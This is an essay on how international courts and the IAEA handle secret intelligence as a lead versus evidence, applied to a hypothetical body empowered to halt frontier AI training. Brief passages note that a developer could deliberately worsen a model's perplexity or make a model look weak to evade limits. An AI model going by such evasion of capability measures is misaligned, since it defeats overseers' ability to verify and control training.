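# Secret Information as a Lead and as Evidence in International Findings, with Application to Halts on Frontier AI Training

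## What separates a lead from evidence, and why it matters for an AI training halt

International courts, weapons inspectorates and sanctions committees rely on information that governments collect in secret. They have few investigators of their own and often start work years after the event, while a state with satellites and informants may have watched it happen. But a government that shares a secret usually wants it to stay secret, and a ruling against someone should normally rest on material that the person can see and contest. Many of these bodies therefore try to separate using secret information to guide an investigation from using it to prove a case. Any international body with the power to stop the training of an advanced AI model would face the same problem.

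Suppose a state tells such a body, in confidence, that a laboratory has trained a model past the capability limit agreed by the member states. The state learned this by intercepting a conversation between two engineers, and it wants to keep the interception secret from the laboratory. The body could use the tip as a reason to inspect the laboratory, then test the model and rule on the results, or it could order a halt on the tip alone. The laboratory can dispute how inspectors ran their tests, but if the body orders an immediate halt, the laboratory loses an expensive training run because of a conversation it has never heard about and might be able to explain.

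### The terms

The tip in this example is secret information, meaning information whose provider forbids or limits its disclosure. The provider here is a state, but it could also be a company or a whistleblower, and the information could be a commercial secret or a technical detail too dangerous to publish. *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (Chesterman, 2006) uses the narrower term "secret intelligence" for what states collect covertly from people, communications and images.

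A lead is information that a body uses only to decide where to look, whom to ask or what to test. Evidence is material that the body weighs when deciding whether a fact is proven. Whether an intercept is a lead or evidence depends only on how the body uses it.

A binding finding is a ruling of fact that creates or triggers legal duties for a state, company or person, known as the affected party. A ruling that a model has crossed the agreed limit, so that its developer must stop training, is binding, but an inspector's note that the model passed a certain test is not. The standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it makes a binding finding. Civil courts often require only that a claim be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A lead doesn't have to meet either standard, although a body with few inspectors would want some reason to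 believe a tip before investigating it for a month.

Provider's consent is the permission a body needs before it passes on secret information or uses it as evidence. It reflects originator control, a rule among intelligence services that the service that collected a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it and how they may use it, even after sharing it. If the state in the example got its intercept from an ally, the ally has to agree as well. Outsiders can rarely check what the provider has promised to whom. Chesterman found few treaties that deal directly with intelligence, and the main exception is a small number of sharing agreements between allies, which are themselves classified. War crimes courts have adopted the idea in their procedure as lead-only terms, which let them use a state's information solely to generate new evidence. The best-known versions are Rule 70 of the Yugoslavia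 tribunal and Article 54(3)(e) of the International Criminal Court's statute.

Companies have similar protection for trade secrets. The world trade agreement on intellectual property, which Chesterman quotes, requires that firms be able to stop others from disclosing or using their commercially valuable secrets without consent in ways contrary to honest commercial practice. It also lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

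### A scale of uses

A body can lean on the tip to very different degrees.

- It can open an inquiry. It asks the laboratory for its training records, which it would not otherwise have done this month.
- It can choose what to test. The engineers were talking about automated AI research, so the inspectors test for that and leave other skills for later.
- It can support other evidence. The tests come back ambiguous, and the body treats the tip as a reason to read them as a violation.
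- It can decide the matter on the tip alone, with no inspection or with one that found nothing.

A tip is a lead if the body uses it only to open an inquiry or choose a test. Once the body uses the tip to resolve an ambiguous result, it is evidence, whatever the body calls it in the written ruling, because the finding might have gone the other way without it.

In practice, it is easy to cross the line between a lead and evidence without noticing. For *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings*, Hawthorne Ripley interviewed prosecutors and former US intelligence officials. Agencies that refuse to have their sources revealed in open court may still suggest witnesses to interview or give investigators context. Suggesting a witness fits the definition of a lead. Context is harder to classify, because background that helps an investigator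 understand a chain of command will also help her decide which witness to believe.

Supporting evidence also has to come from a source independent of the secret information it is said to confirm. Suppose one of the two engineers later gives the inspectors an interview and repeats what he said on the intercepted call. The body now has two documents that come from the same source. If it does not know how the state got its information, which is quite likely under originator control, it may count him as two sources.

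### Why draw the line at all

The affected party can answer only what it sees. The engineers may have been discussing a rival's model, a forecast, or a test that they later found to be broken, and only the laboratory could say so. Secrecy therefore makes a finding less accurate as well as less fair. Lawyers distinguish open material, which the affected party may see, from closed material, which only the deciding body may see. The affected party sometimes receives a gist, or summary, of the closed material so that it has something to answer. The amount disclosed varies a lot. Chesterman contrasts criminal trials, whose rules call for disclosure of the sources of evidence, with sanctions regimes that freeze the assets of named people while disclosing little about why.

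Outsiders are in a similar position because they can check only what the body publishes. This matters more for an international body than for a national court, because the international body usually depends on states to carry out its rulings, including states that never saw the tip. Chesterman links the prominence of intelligence-sharing at the United Nations to the open use of intelligence to justify the 2003 war in Iraq. The case for that war centred on stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist.

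Providers also have their own interests. Ripley describes a small UN research unit of the 1990s that drew on member states' intelligence and covered the 1996 conflict in eastern Zaire. After attacks there by US-backed rebels, US agencies appear to have fed the UN's peacekeeping department disinformation about how many refugees remained in the camps. Withholding information selectively can distort a case as much as a false report. David Crane, the founding chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, had once worked for US defence intelligence, but he told Ripley that the US agencies gave him nothing because it was not in the US interest.

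I think the last of these three reasons would apply most often to AI. The states best placed to spy on a frontier laboratory have AI industries of their own, which would benefit greatly from a halt at a foreign competitor.

### What a strict line costs

A body that refuses to count secret information as evidence will sometimes fail to prove real violations. Ripley notes that international courts may convict too rarely because states do not share the evidence they have.

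An example with invented numbers shows the drawback of a strict line between leads and evidence. Suppose the inspectors begin with a 10% chance that the laboratory crossed the limit, or odds of 1 to 9. A test gives a result that is six times as likely from a model over the limit as from one under it, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. If such tips are four times as likely when the allegation is true as when it is false, and the tip is independent of the test, counting the tip raises the odds to 24 to 9, or about 73%. Under a standard of "more likely than not", the body can prove the violation only if it counts the tip. A strict line would therefore require it to find the violation unproven even though it has good reason to believe the violation occurred.

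The other objection is that a secret lead influences the finding even when it is not used as evidence, because inspectors look harder where the tip pointed. If they run twenty independent tests on an innocent laboratory, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A ruling that cites the one alarming test but omits the tip that prompted all the testing would make the case look stronger than it is. Disclosing every test, including the clean ones, would correct much of this distortion without exposing the tip's provider.

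I don't think either objection justifies abandoning the distinction between a lead and evidence. The first shows that the distinction has a drawback, which a body might reduce by accepting a weaker standard of proof for a short, reversible order than for a long one. The second, about testing, shows that keeping the tip out of the ruling is not enough.

### What a training trigger is

A training trigger is a condition that obliges developers to halt or limit training once someone finds that it holds. The condition can concern how much computing power a developer uses or what the resulting model can do. The trigger body is the hypothetical international body that would make this finding.

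The case for acting during training rather than after it is largely practical. Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can hardly prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. A violation may therefore become irreversible during the months that a body spends turning a lead into evidence.

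Compute is easier to measure than capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute as the trigger for a global pause because inspectors can check it early, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The paper would use broad capability tests only to adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient. That adjustment could be large. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that took 10^25 operations to train one year might take about 3 × 10^24 the next by the lowest estimate, or under 2 × 10^23 by the highest.

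A capability-based trigger avoids this by looking at the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the most specific recent suggestion on November 22. Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one, and its log-perplexity, or loss, over $N$ tokens is

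$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Lower is better. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

Even this number can be disputed. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic, a rival developer, splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two equally able models each have a total loss of 700 on a passage, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token and one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on the post, raised a worse problem, which is that a developer could probably increase its model's perplexity on purpose while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring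 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve, but he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

Not everyone who wants to slow AI wants a halt. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but said this "does not mean halting model training". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and outlines legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's first voluntary step is modest and is triggered by a model's capability. The company will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before applying it to research on making future models more capable, as Häggström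 (2026) reports with some scorn in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues instead for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown.

### The secrets a trigger body would receive

State intelligence would matter most where a developer is hiding something. The difficulties Barnett lists for a training limit are also likely subjects of tips: smuggled chips that appear in no formal records, chips in military data centres that a state will not open to inspectors, and classified research programmes. A developer might also spread one large training run over many small sites, and Barnett suggests that governments could have intelligence agencies look for such operations.

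Much of the rest would come from inside companies. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and those are among the less sensitive numbers. Employees might report a hidden training run, or a model deliberately made to look weak. Test results could be hazardous, for instance if they show which steps of making a biological weapon a model gets right. Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. They would see much that they could not freely repeat.

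One small outside review of this kind already exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that account relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and tried to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its own conclusions, so that readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

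A trigger can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Nicholas Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, judging by its expected future models and overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible. But to confirm or contest the determination, a trigger body would need the company's internal projections, and an intercepted conversation would be a poor substitute for them.

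### Whether such a body exists

As of early December 2026, no international body appears to have the power to make such a finding. Six US companies signed the White House accord of September 29, which contains voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions approvingly, but it would only carry information. A draft treaty on superintelligence remains a proposal by researchers.

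The nearest diplomatic opportunity is British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's push for the G20 group of large economies to reach an AI deal in 2027, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Incident reports and safety checks could give a future trigger body both leads and evidence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs support from the United States and China. Those two governments would probably also supply many of the tips, often about each other's laboratories.

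## Accepting secret information on the condition that it serves only as a lead

Since the 1990s, war crimes courts have accepted secret information on the condition that it serves only as a lead. One of them nearly lost its first trial because its prosecutors misused this arrangement. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wrote the original version, Rule 70. Ripley found that the tribunal developed its standards to get as much intelligence as possible from US agencies, and that later tribunals copied or adapted them.

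### Rule 70 clause by clause

The tribunal adopted most of the rule between October 1994 and July 1997. Its appeals judges quote the full text in the ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002). Paragraph (A) protects a party's own working papers and has no bearing on secrets from states. The rest works like this:

- Paragraph (B) covers information that someone gave the prosecutor in confidence and that the prosecutor has used solely to generate new evidence. The prosecutor may not disclose it, or its origin, without the provider's consent. Even with consent, the accused must see it before it goes into evidence.
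- Paragraph (C) applies once the provider has consented and the prosecutor has chosen to present the information. The judges may not order either side to produce anything more that came from the same provider, and they may not summon the provider to get it.
- Under paragraph (D), a witness who presents the information may refuse, on grounds of confidentiality, to answer questions about it or where it came from.
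- Paragraph (E) preserves the accused's right to challenge the evidence, except where (C) and (D) limit it.
- Under paragraph (F), the judges may extend the same protection to information that the defence holds.
- Paragraph (G) leaves the judges free to exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs its probative value, which is how much it helps to prove the point.

Until the provider consents, the prosecutor can use the information to decide whom to interview or where to search, but cannot show it to the court or the accused. The information can become evidence once the provider consents, but the provider still controls how much the court gets. A state that has given the prosecutor fifty documents can release only the most damaging one, and the judges cannot order anyone to produce the other forty-nine. If they think the one document is misleading without the rest,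 they can only exclude it.

### What judges may check

The 2002 decision came out of the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president. Prosecutors wanted to call an official of a foreign government, whose name the public version of the decision leaves out. The trial judges held that Rule 70 did not apply to him because they were not satisfied that the government had offered him to help generate new evidence. They added that the prosecutors could have found him anyway, and that he only confirmed what the prosecutors already knew. The judges then ordered protections designed to match the prosecutors' request, including limits on cross-examination and seats in court for two government representatives.

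The government still appealed, though it did not object to the protections themselves. It objected that judges had removed Rule 70 status after the fact, without hearing from the government, and could now do the same to every document and witness it had ever supplied, which in its view made the rule "a dead letter".

The appeals judges sided with the government on each point of interpretation. Paragraph (B) concerns how the prosecutor has used the information, so the provider's reasons for giving it are irrelevant. The rule can still protect a state that hands over a file hoping to see it used in court.

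They also held that the word "solely" no longer applies once the provider consents to use in court. Paragraphs (C) and (D) protect information that a prosecutor is presenting as evidence, which by definition is no longer being used solely to find other evidence. If the condition still applied after consent, nobody could claim the protections meant to follow from consent.

Finally, the appeals judges held that a trial court may check only whether the provider in fact gave the information in confidence. It can settle that by looking at the document, asking the provider or accepting the prosecutor's "mere assertion". If there is doubt, it should let the provider make written submissions before it rules.

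This makes the promise to providers dependable, as intended, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the prosecutor's office checks whether the information was used only as a lead. A prosecutor could read a confidential file, let it shape her opinion of every later witness and never mention it. The appeals judges recognised that prosecutors and governments might abuse the rule, and pointed to paragraph (G) as a safeguard. But judges can exclude only material that someone offers in evidence, so paragraph (G) does not cover a file that the prosecutor keeps to herself.

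Where a provider does want its information used in court, setting terms that are too strict can lead judges to exclude it under paragraph (G). *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*, a digest of rulings from the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunals' remaining work, includes the case of General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces during the 1999 Kosovo war. Prosecutors wanted him as a witness, but the provider's terms required the defence to get approval before questioning him on anything outside the agreed topics. The trial judges excluded his testimony, and the appeals judges upheld them in April 2007. To get approval, the defence would have had to reveal its line of questioning to the provider, who would have had to tell the general, and he would then have come prepared. The judges could exclude him without waiting for this to happen. Three months later, the appeals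 judges of the Rwanda tribunal held that a provider's restrictions take effect only after the trial judges have found them compatible with a fair trial.

### The Rome Statute's version

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar clause. Article 54(3)(e), quoted in the trial judges' *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), allows the prosecutor to promise confidentiality for material that he obtains "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". The promise holds at every stage of the case unless the provider consents to disclosure. The article depends on why the prosecutor obtained the information, whereas Rule 70(B) depends on how he has used it, and this difference later mattered. An ICC prosecutor who collects documents under the article mainly to find exhibits for trial has misapplied it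 from the start, even if the provider later agrees to release them.

*Rome Statute Art. 93(8)* is the matching clause for states that answer a request from the court. A state may send documents in confidence, and the prosecutor may use them only to generate new evidence. If the state later consents to disclosure, on its own initiative or at the prosecutor's request, the documents can serve as evidence. The court's Rule 82 requires that the accused see them in good time and, like Rule 70(C), stops judges from demanding more from the same provider.

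Article 67(2) of the treaty also requires the prosecutor to show the defence exculpatory evidence as soon as practicable. This is evidence that he believes tends to show innocence, reduces guilt or undermines the credibility of the prosecution's case. If it is unclear whether something qualifies, the court decides. The article makes no exception for secret material. A document from a confidential source can therefore fall under both articles, in which case the prosecutor has promised the source never to disclose it but must show it to the defence.

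### The Lubanga case

This happened in the ICC's first trial. Thomas Lubanga Dyilo led a militia in the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and prosecutors charged him with recruiting and using child soldiers. His trial was due to open on 23 June 2008. On 13 June the judges stayed it, meaning they suspended it indefinitely.

The prosecutors held 207 items that might have helped Lubanga, but they could not show him any of them. They classed 95 as potentially exculpatory and 112 as material to preparing his defence. Three quarters came from the United Nations. The prosecutors said the undisclosed evidence included indications that Lubanga had acted under duress, that he had tried to demobilise child soldiers, and that Uganda and Rwanda controlled his militia. They insisted that none of it would affect the verdict. The judges could not check this claim because the agreements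 with the providers kept most of the documents from them too. The judges offered to keep everything confidential, but at least two providers, including the UN, refused to let them see the documents.

The prosecutors had got into this position by using lead-only terms to collect trial evidence. When the presiding judge asked whether the agreements covered only leads, the prosecution answered "not at all". It had aimed to get the material quickly, pick out what it wanted to use at trial and then ask for permission. The ICC's trial judges called this "a wholesale and serious abuse" of Article 54(3)(e). Another ICC judge had found the same practice in a second Congolese case, where the prosecutors had gathered 1,632 documents on confidential terms for a case about a single day's attack on one village.

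A memorandum between the court and the UN's peacekeeping mission in Congo made every document from the mission confidential unless a senior UN official specified otherwise in writing. Lubanga's lawyers said that one of the protected documents was already public.

The prosecutor had a serious answer to the judges, which the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) summarises. He argued that nobody can sort leads from evidence on receipt. His office had collected the documents before it chose its cases, so it could not know which would incriminate or clear someone it had not yet charged. He read Article 54(3)(e) as setting only what he may do with documents before he has to go back to the provider, not as dividing them into two classes. He added that without the promise he would not have received the documents, so the defence would not have seen them either.

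On 21 October 2008 the appeals judges dismissed his appeal unanimously, but they accepted part of the argument. They agreed that a prosecutor may be unable to predict how confidential material will turn out to be useful, and that it may become evidence later. They also read the trial judges' word "exceptional" as a limit on the purpose of the agreements, with no cap on the number of documents. What particularly concerned them was that he had accepted large amounts of material whose relevance he could not judge, on terms that kept it even from the judges. They set out what should happen instead:

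1. The judges read the material with only the prosecutor present and decide whether he would have to disclose it if it were not confidential.
2. If he would, he tells the provider about the ruling and asks for consent.
3. If the provider refuses, the judges may not order disclosure. They decide whether other measures can still protect the accused, and if nothing can make the trial fair, they may stay it.

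The appeals judges relied partly on a European Court of Human Rights judgment from 2000, *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom*. The European Court held that a trial is unfair if the prosecution itself decides whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs the importance of concealed information to the defence.

The ruling addresses the sorting problem by making it less important whether a document is labeled a lead or evidence on receipt. If a lead can later become evidence, that first label settles very little. It matters more that someone other than the investigator can read the document later, when its meaning has become clear.

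The terms of that reading caused a further dispute. While the appeal was pending, the prosecutors asked the trial judges to resume the case, and the judges refused in the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application to Lift the Stay of Proceedings* (2008). By then the UN had agreed to release 53 documents in full and 83 with redactions. It would let the judges read the rest and take notes, but they would have to return the documents and black out any quotation or paraphrase in their notes until the appeals judges accepted the same terms. The trial judges said they could not work this way because they needed to keep the file throughout the trial, since a document that looks irrelevant in the first week may matter after the tenth witness. They also said that they had to give detailed written reasons and that the appeals judges had to be able to see everything they had seen.

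Six non-governmental organisations had supplied another 52 documents, and the prosecutors thought they might be able to disclose only three of them, in redacted form. But by mid-October all the providers had agreed to give both sets of judges unrestricted access. The trial opened in January 2009, seven months late.

### Whether confidentiality brings in more intelligence

Defenders of strict confidentiality argue that states would otherwise share nothing. The United States made a version of this argument after ICTY trial judges ordered it to produce intercepted conversations of Dragoljub Ojdanić, a Yugoslav general on trial there. The ICTY's *Decision on Request of the United States of America for Review* (2006) records the US objection that if such orders were easy to get, nobody would bother to negotiate for information under Rule 70. That is an interested party's prediction, so independent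 evidence would be useful.

The most relevant study is *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book that the political scientists Carnegie and Carson circulated in draft. It explains why a state that can prove a violation often keeps quiet. The state gains if others punish the violator, but it loses if the violator learns how it was caught and adapts. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, an internal assessment concluded that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. An organisation that can act on a secret without spreading it, which Carnegie and Carson compare to a bank vault, lets the state benefit with less risk that the violator will adapt. They apply the same reasoning to companies' commercial secrets. In a 1998 dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada held back business information that could have helped to clear it.

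Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the theory on nuclear weapons. They assembled new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and analysed the full set of proliferation cases. They conclude that when the agency protected intelligence better, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their summary doesn't include the size of either effect, so it can't be used to estimate how much more intelligence a given reform would bring.

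A trigger body could draw only limited lessons from this. An agency is likely to tighten its security when governments are already worried about proliferation, and that worry alone could increase sharing. A fall in suspected facilities could also mean that violators had learned to hide them better. Apart from the agency's own, the archives listed in *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* are mostly American, so the evidence may be a better guide to the US government's behavior than to the Chinese government's.

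More importantly, the study concerns keeping intelligence from spreading, and doesn't test whether states share more when the recipient also promises to use the intelligence only as a lead. An agency could guard a secret perfectly and still base a ruling on it. The study is therefore stronger evidence for secure handling than for lead-only terms.

Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that the arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence, because they choose what to share. Ripley reports that war crimes prosecutors have sometimes chosen cases where they could expect cooperation over cases involving larger-scale crimes. A trigger body that relied on tips could end up inspecting mainly the laboratories that the best-informed governments wanted inspected.

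### What an intake agreement has to settle

An intake agreement would first have to name who may read the material. A provider will usually prefer a short list of investigators, but that arrangement halted the Lubanga trial. Someone independent of the investigators has to be able to read everything, keep it until the case ends and give reasons that an appeal body can check against the original. The ICC gave this job to the trial judges, who would then have read closed material about a man whose guilt they had to decide. Lubanga's lawyers accepted that the judges might see incriminating documents. A trigger body could give the job to a separate panel instead.

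Choosing who reads the intelligence would be harder for AI than it was for Congo. Washington would probably object to a Chinese official reading its intercepts from a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing would object to the reverse. The reader also has to understand how developers train models. Suppose an engineer on the intercepted call remarks that the alarming loss figure was an average per token and that their new model splits text into more tokens. An intelligence officer might well skip that remark, even though it could clear the laboratory.

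The agreement must also say what happens when someone finds a remark in the secret information that helps the laboratory. Under pure lead-only terms, the laboratory would never hear of it. The prosecutor in the ICC's Lubanga case said that if a provider refused consent to disclosure, he could look for similar evidence elsewhere, provide a summary, formally concede the fact or withdraw the charge. The trial judges had "grave reservations" about using similar evidence instead, because an accused person who is entitled to two helpful documents should get both.

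Conceding the fact looks like the most promising option for a trigger body, which could accept that the loss figure is not comparable with earlier ones without revealing how it knows. This would fail if only the two engineers knew about the figure, because the concession would then expose the interception. In that case the body should drop the part of the allegation that the remark undermines, and the provider should know this before it hands over the tip.

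As a result, some providers will not share information. According to Ripley, material from intelligence agencies that helped the accused has led to shorter sentences and early releases, and agencies consider this when deciding what to share with prosecutors. A trigger body would have to accept the loss of some information, since the alternative is to order halts while hiding evidence that the order is wrong.

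The remaining choice is when to seek release of the information. The ICC's trial judges told the prosecutors in November 2007 that their duty to seek release began as soon as they received exculpatory material. The UN had promised in 2005 only to "endeavour to the extent possible" to agree to such requests. The prosecutors were slow, with requests pending for more than 500 documents in October 2007 and negotiations still under way eight months later, and a developer could finish a training run in that time.

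An agreement for a trigger body should name the official who can consent and set a deadline, in days, for a reply. If the intelligence came from an ally, the provider should find out the ally's position before sharing the tip. The body should ask for consent as soon as the material looks important to either side and treat silence at the deadline as a refusal, so that its inspectors learn early that they must prove the case another way.

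## Turning a lead into evidence that can be shown

A body that may not use a tip as evidence can still use it to find evidence of its own. Weapons inspectors have the most practice at this, especially those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014), national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work, while international inspectors can visit the site and confirm or disprove the allegation, because states see them as legitimate.

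The method showed that processed uranium had been present at three sites Iran had never declared. But it took years, and the agency's full account of what happened at those sites goes beyond its physical evidence.

### The steps from tip to finding

The details vary from case to case, but the work usually runs like this:

1. Inspectors assess the tip. They ask whether the alleged activity is technically possible, whether the source could have known about it, and whether it fits what they already have, such as the state's own declarations and commercial satellite images.
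2. They turn the tip into a question that samples or records can answer. "Does this state want a bomb?" is too broad, but "Has anyone handled uranium in this warehouse?" is manageable.
3. They put the question to the state and ask for access.
4. On site, they take samples, make measurements or copy records. In environmental sampling, they wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the microscopic particles that stick to it.
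5. They check the result for their own mistakes, then invite the state to explain it.
6. They write a finding that rests on what they collected and on the state's answers, so that someone who never saw the tip can follow the reasoning.

The provider's secret is most at risk in the third step, because inspectors cannot ask a useful question without revealing something. The IAEA (2020) reported to its Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee its work, that it had attached detailed information to each letter it sent Iran in 2019 about three suspected sites. It also gave Iran geographical coordinates. If only a handful of people knew about a building, its coordinates may be enough to expose an informant, so the provider has to consent before the letter goes out. The state also learns from the letter what to clean up.

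### What the agency promises about intelligence

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which its Director General wrote for the Board, is the most detailed statement of the agency's policy. The agency uses the term "third-party information" for whatever a state, organisation or person volunteers about another state. The term covers routine trade data, such as refused exports, and information that states collect "through national means", which includes intelligence.

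Third-party information is a very small part of what the agency holds. Accounting reports alone add about 700,000 entries a year. But one photograph from a third party can start an investigation that lasts for years.

The IAEA promises to validate every piece of information before using it, to analyse it thoroughly before acting on it, and to draw conclusions "based on its own verification activities and findings". It acknowledges that some third-party information has not been credible. When a tip needs following up, the agency always approaches the state concerned first.

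In practice, the agency separates leads from evidence less strictly than that last promise suggests. For each state with a safeguards agreement, a team of specialists evaluates everything the agency knows and checks whether it is consistent. The agency uses this evaluation both to decide which inspections to carry out and as the basis for its annual conclusion about the state. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, described the same practice in a remark quoted by Crisis Group, saying that the agency takes nothing "at face value" and considers third-party information together with everything else to reach an independent assessment.

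"Independent" here means that the agency makes up its own mind, not that its conclusion would be the same without the intelligence. Information that a team weighs in reaching its conclusion is evidence, even if the team also inspects the site.

Intelligence can also block a favourable conclusion without proving a violation. The agency can conclude that all nuclear material in a state is in peaceful use only if it has found no indication that it considers a concern, so a credible but unresolved tip can prevent that conclusion. An inspectorate should not vouch for a state that it has good reason to doubt, but withholding assurance can itself have consequences, as it did for Iran.

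### The objection to "intelligence-driven" inspections

*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that Russian diplomats mocked the IAEA's "information-driven" safeguards as "intelligence-driven". Russia feared that bad information could give the United States and its allies cover to interfere in countries friendly to Moscow. Iran's ambassador argued that Western states wanted a way into the national security affairs of weaker states.

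Hibbs points out that a state may degrade its photographs before sharing them, to hide how good its cameras are, which makes them harder to authenticate. *The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report*, a post on the blog Arms Control Law, complained that the IAEA had never explained how it authenticates intelligence or who on its staff is qualified to do so. The August 2014 paper lists several layers of internal review but says much less about how to tell a genuine document from a forgery.

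Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, defends the agency's authority in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She argues that it comes from the safeguards agreements themselves, which give the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. Board decisions between 1991 and 1993, including one on North Korea, confirmed this authority and the agency's right to use all relevant information in exercising it. Before 1991, the agency concentrated on the sites that states declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Rockwood warns that if critics of this authority won, a state like Iran could stop inspectors from investigating signs of hidden work.

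Her argument about whether the agency may use intelligence is convincing, but a state could accept it and still ask how much of a finding should depend on documents the state has never seen. Member states have mostly tolerated this uncertainty, and the IAEA's General Conference was still welcoming the 2014 clarifications a decade later.

### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran is the best case for testing the policy because the agency has published much about it. The current investigation began in 2018, after Israel stole an archive of documents on Iran's past nuclear weapons work and shared it with the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran and pressed the agency to investigate. The agency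 also had other leads. Rafael Grossi, who became Director General in 2019, said that anything new from third parties added to substantial information the agency had held for years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA has 'serious concern' on undeclared nuke material, activities in Iran*.

Publicity put the physical evidence at risk. From early November 2018, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground at the warehouse. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and still found uranium.

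The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) gives the results. The particles were "anthropogenic", meaning that people had processed the uranium. Some were natural uranium, some slightly depleted and some low-enriched, with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium is in a reactor. A single spill of ordinary ore could not have left this mixture.

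Iran did not answer the agency's questions about the three other sites. The agency sent reminders, and in late January 2020 it told Iran that inspectors wanted to visit two of the sites, Varamin and Marivan, within days. Iran refused. Its ambassador said that "fabricated information" from intelligence services created no obligation, according to AFP's *Iran says 'no obligation' to let UN nuclear watchdog into certain sites* (2020). Crisis Group quotes an Iranian envoy's argument that no country opens its territory to inspection merely because its enemy has made allegations. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran agreed to let the inspectors in. They found processed uranium at both sites.

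The fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had nothing left to sample because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004, and the agency decided that another visit would have no value. But the tip concerned a drilled disc of uranium metal, so inspectors could follow it up elsewhere by checking the quantities of uranium metal that Iran had already declared. They eventually found that material was missing from the accounts of experiments carried out between 1995 and 2000 at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, and that measurement error could not explain the gap, though Iran disputes the calculation.

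### What the samples proved

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The report draws on "all safeguards-relevant information", which includes material from third parties. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarise it site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They have long been critical of Iran and think the report is too cautious.

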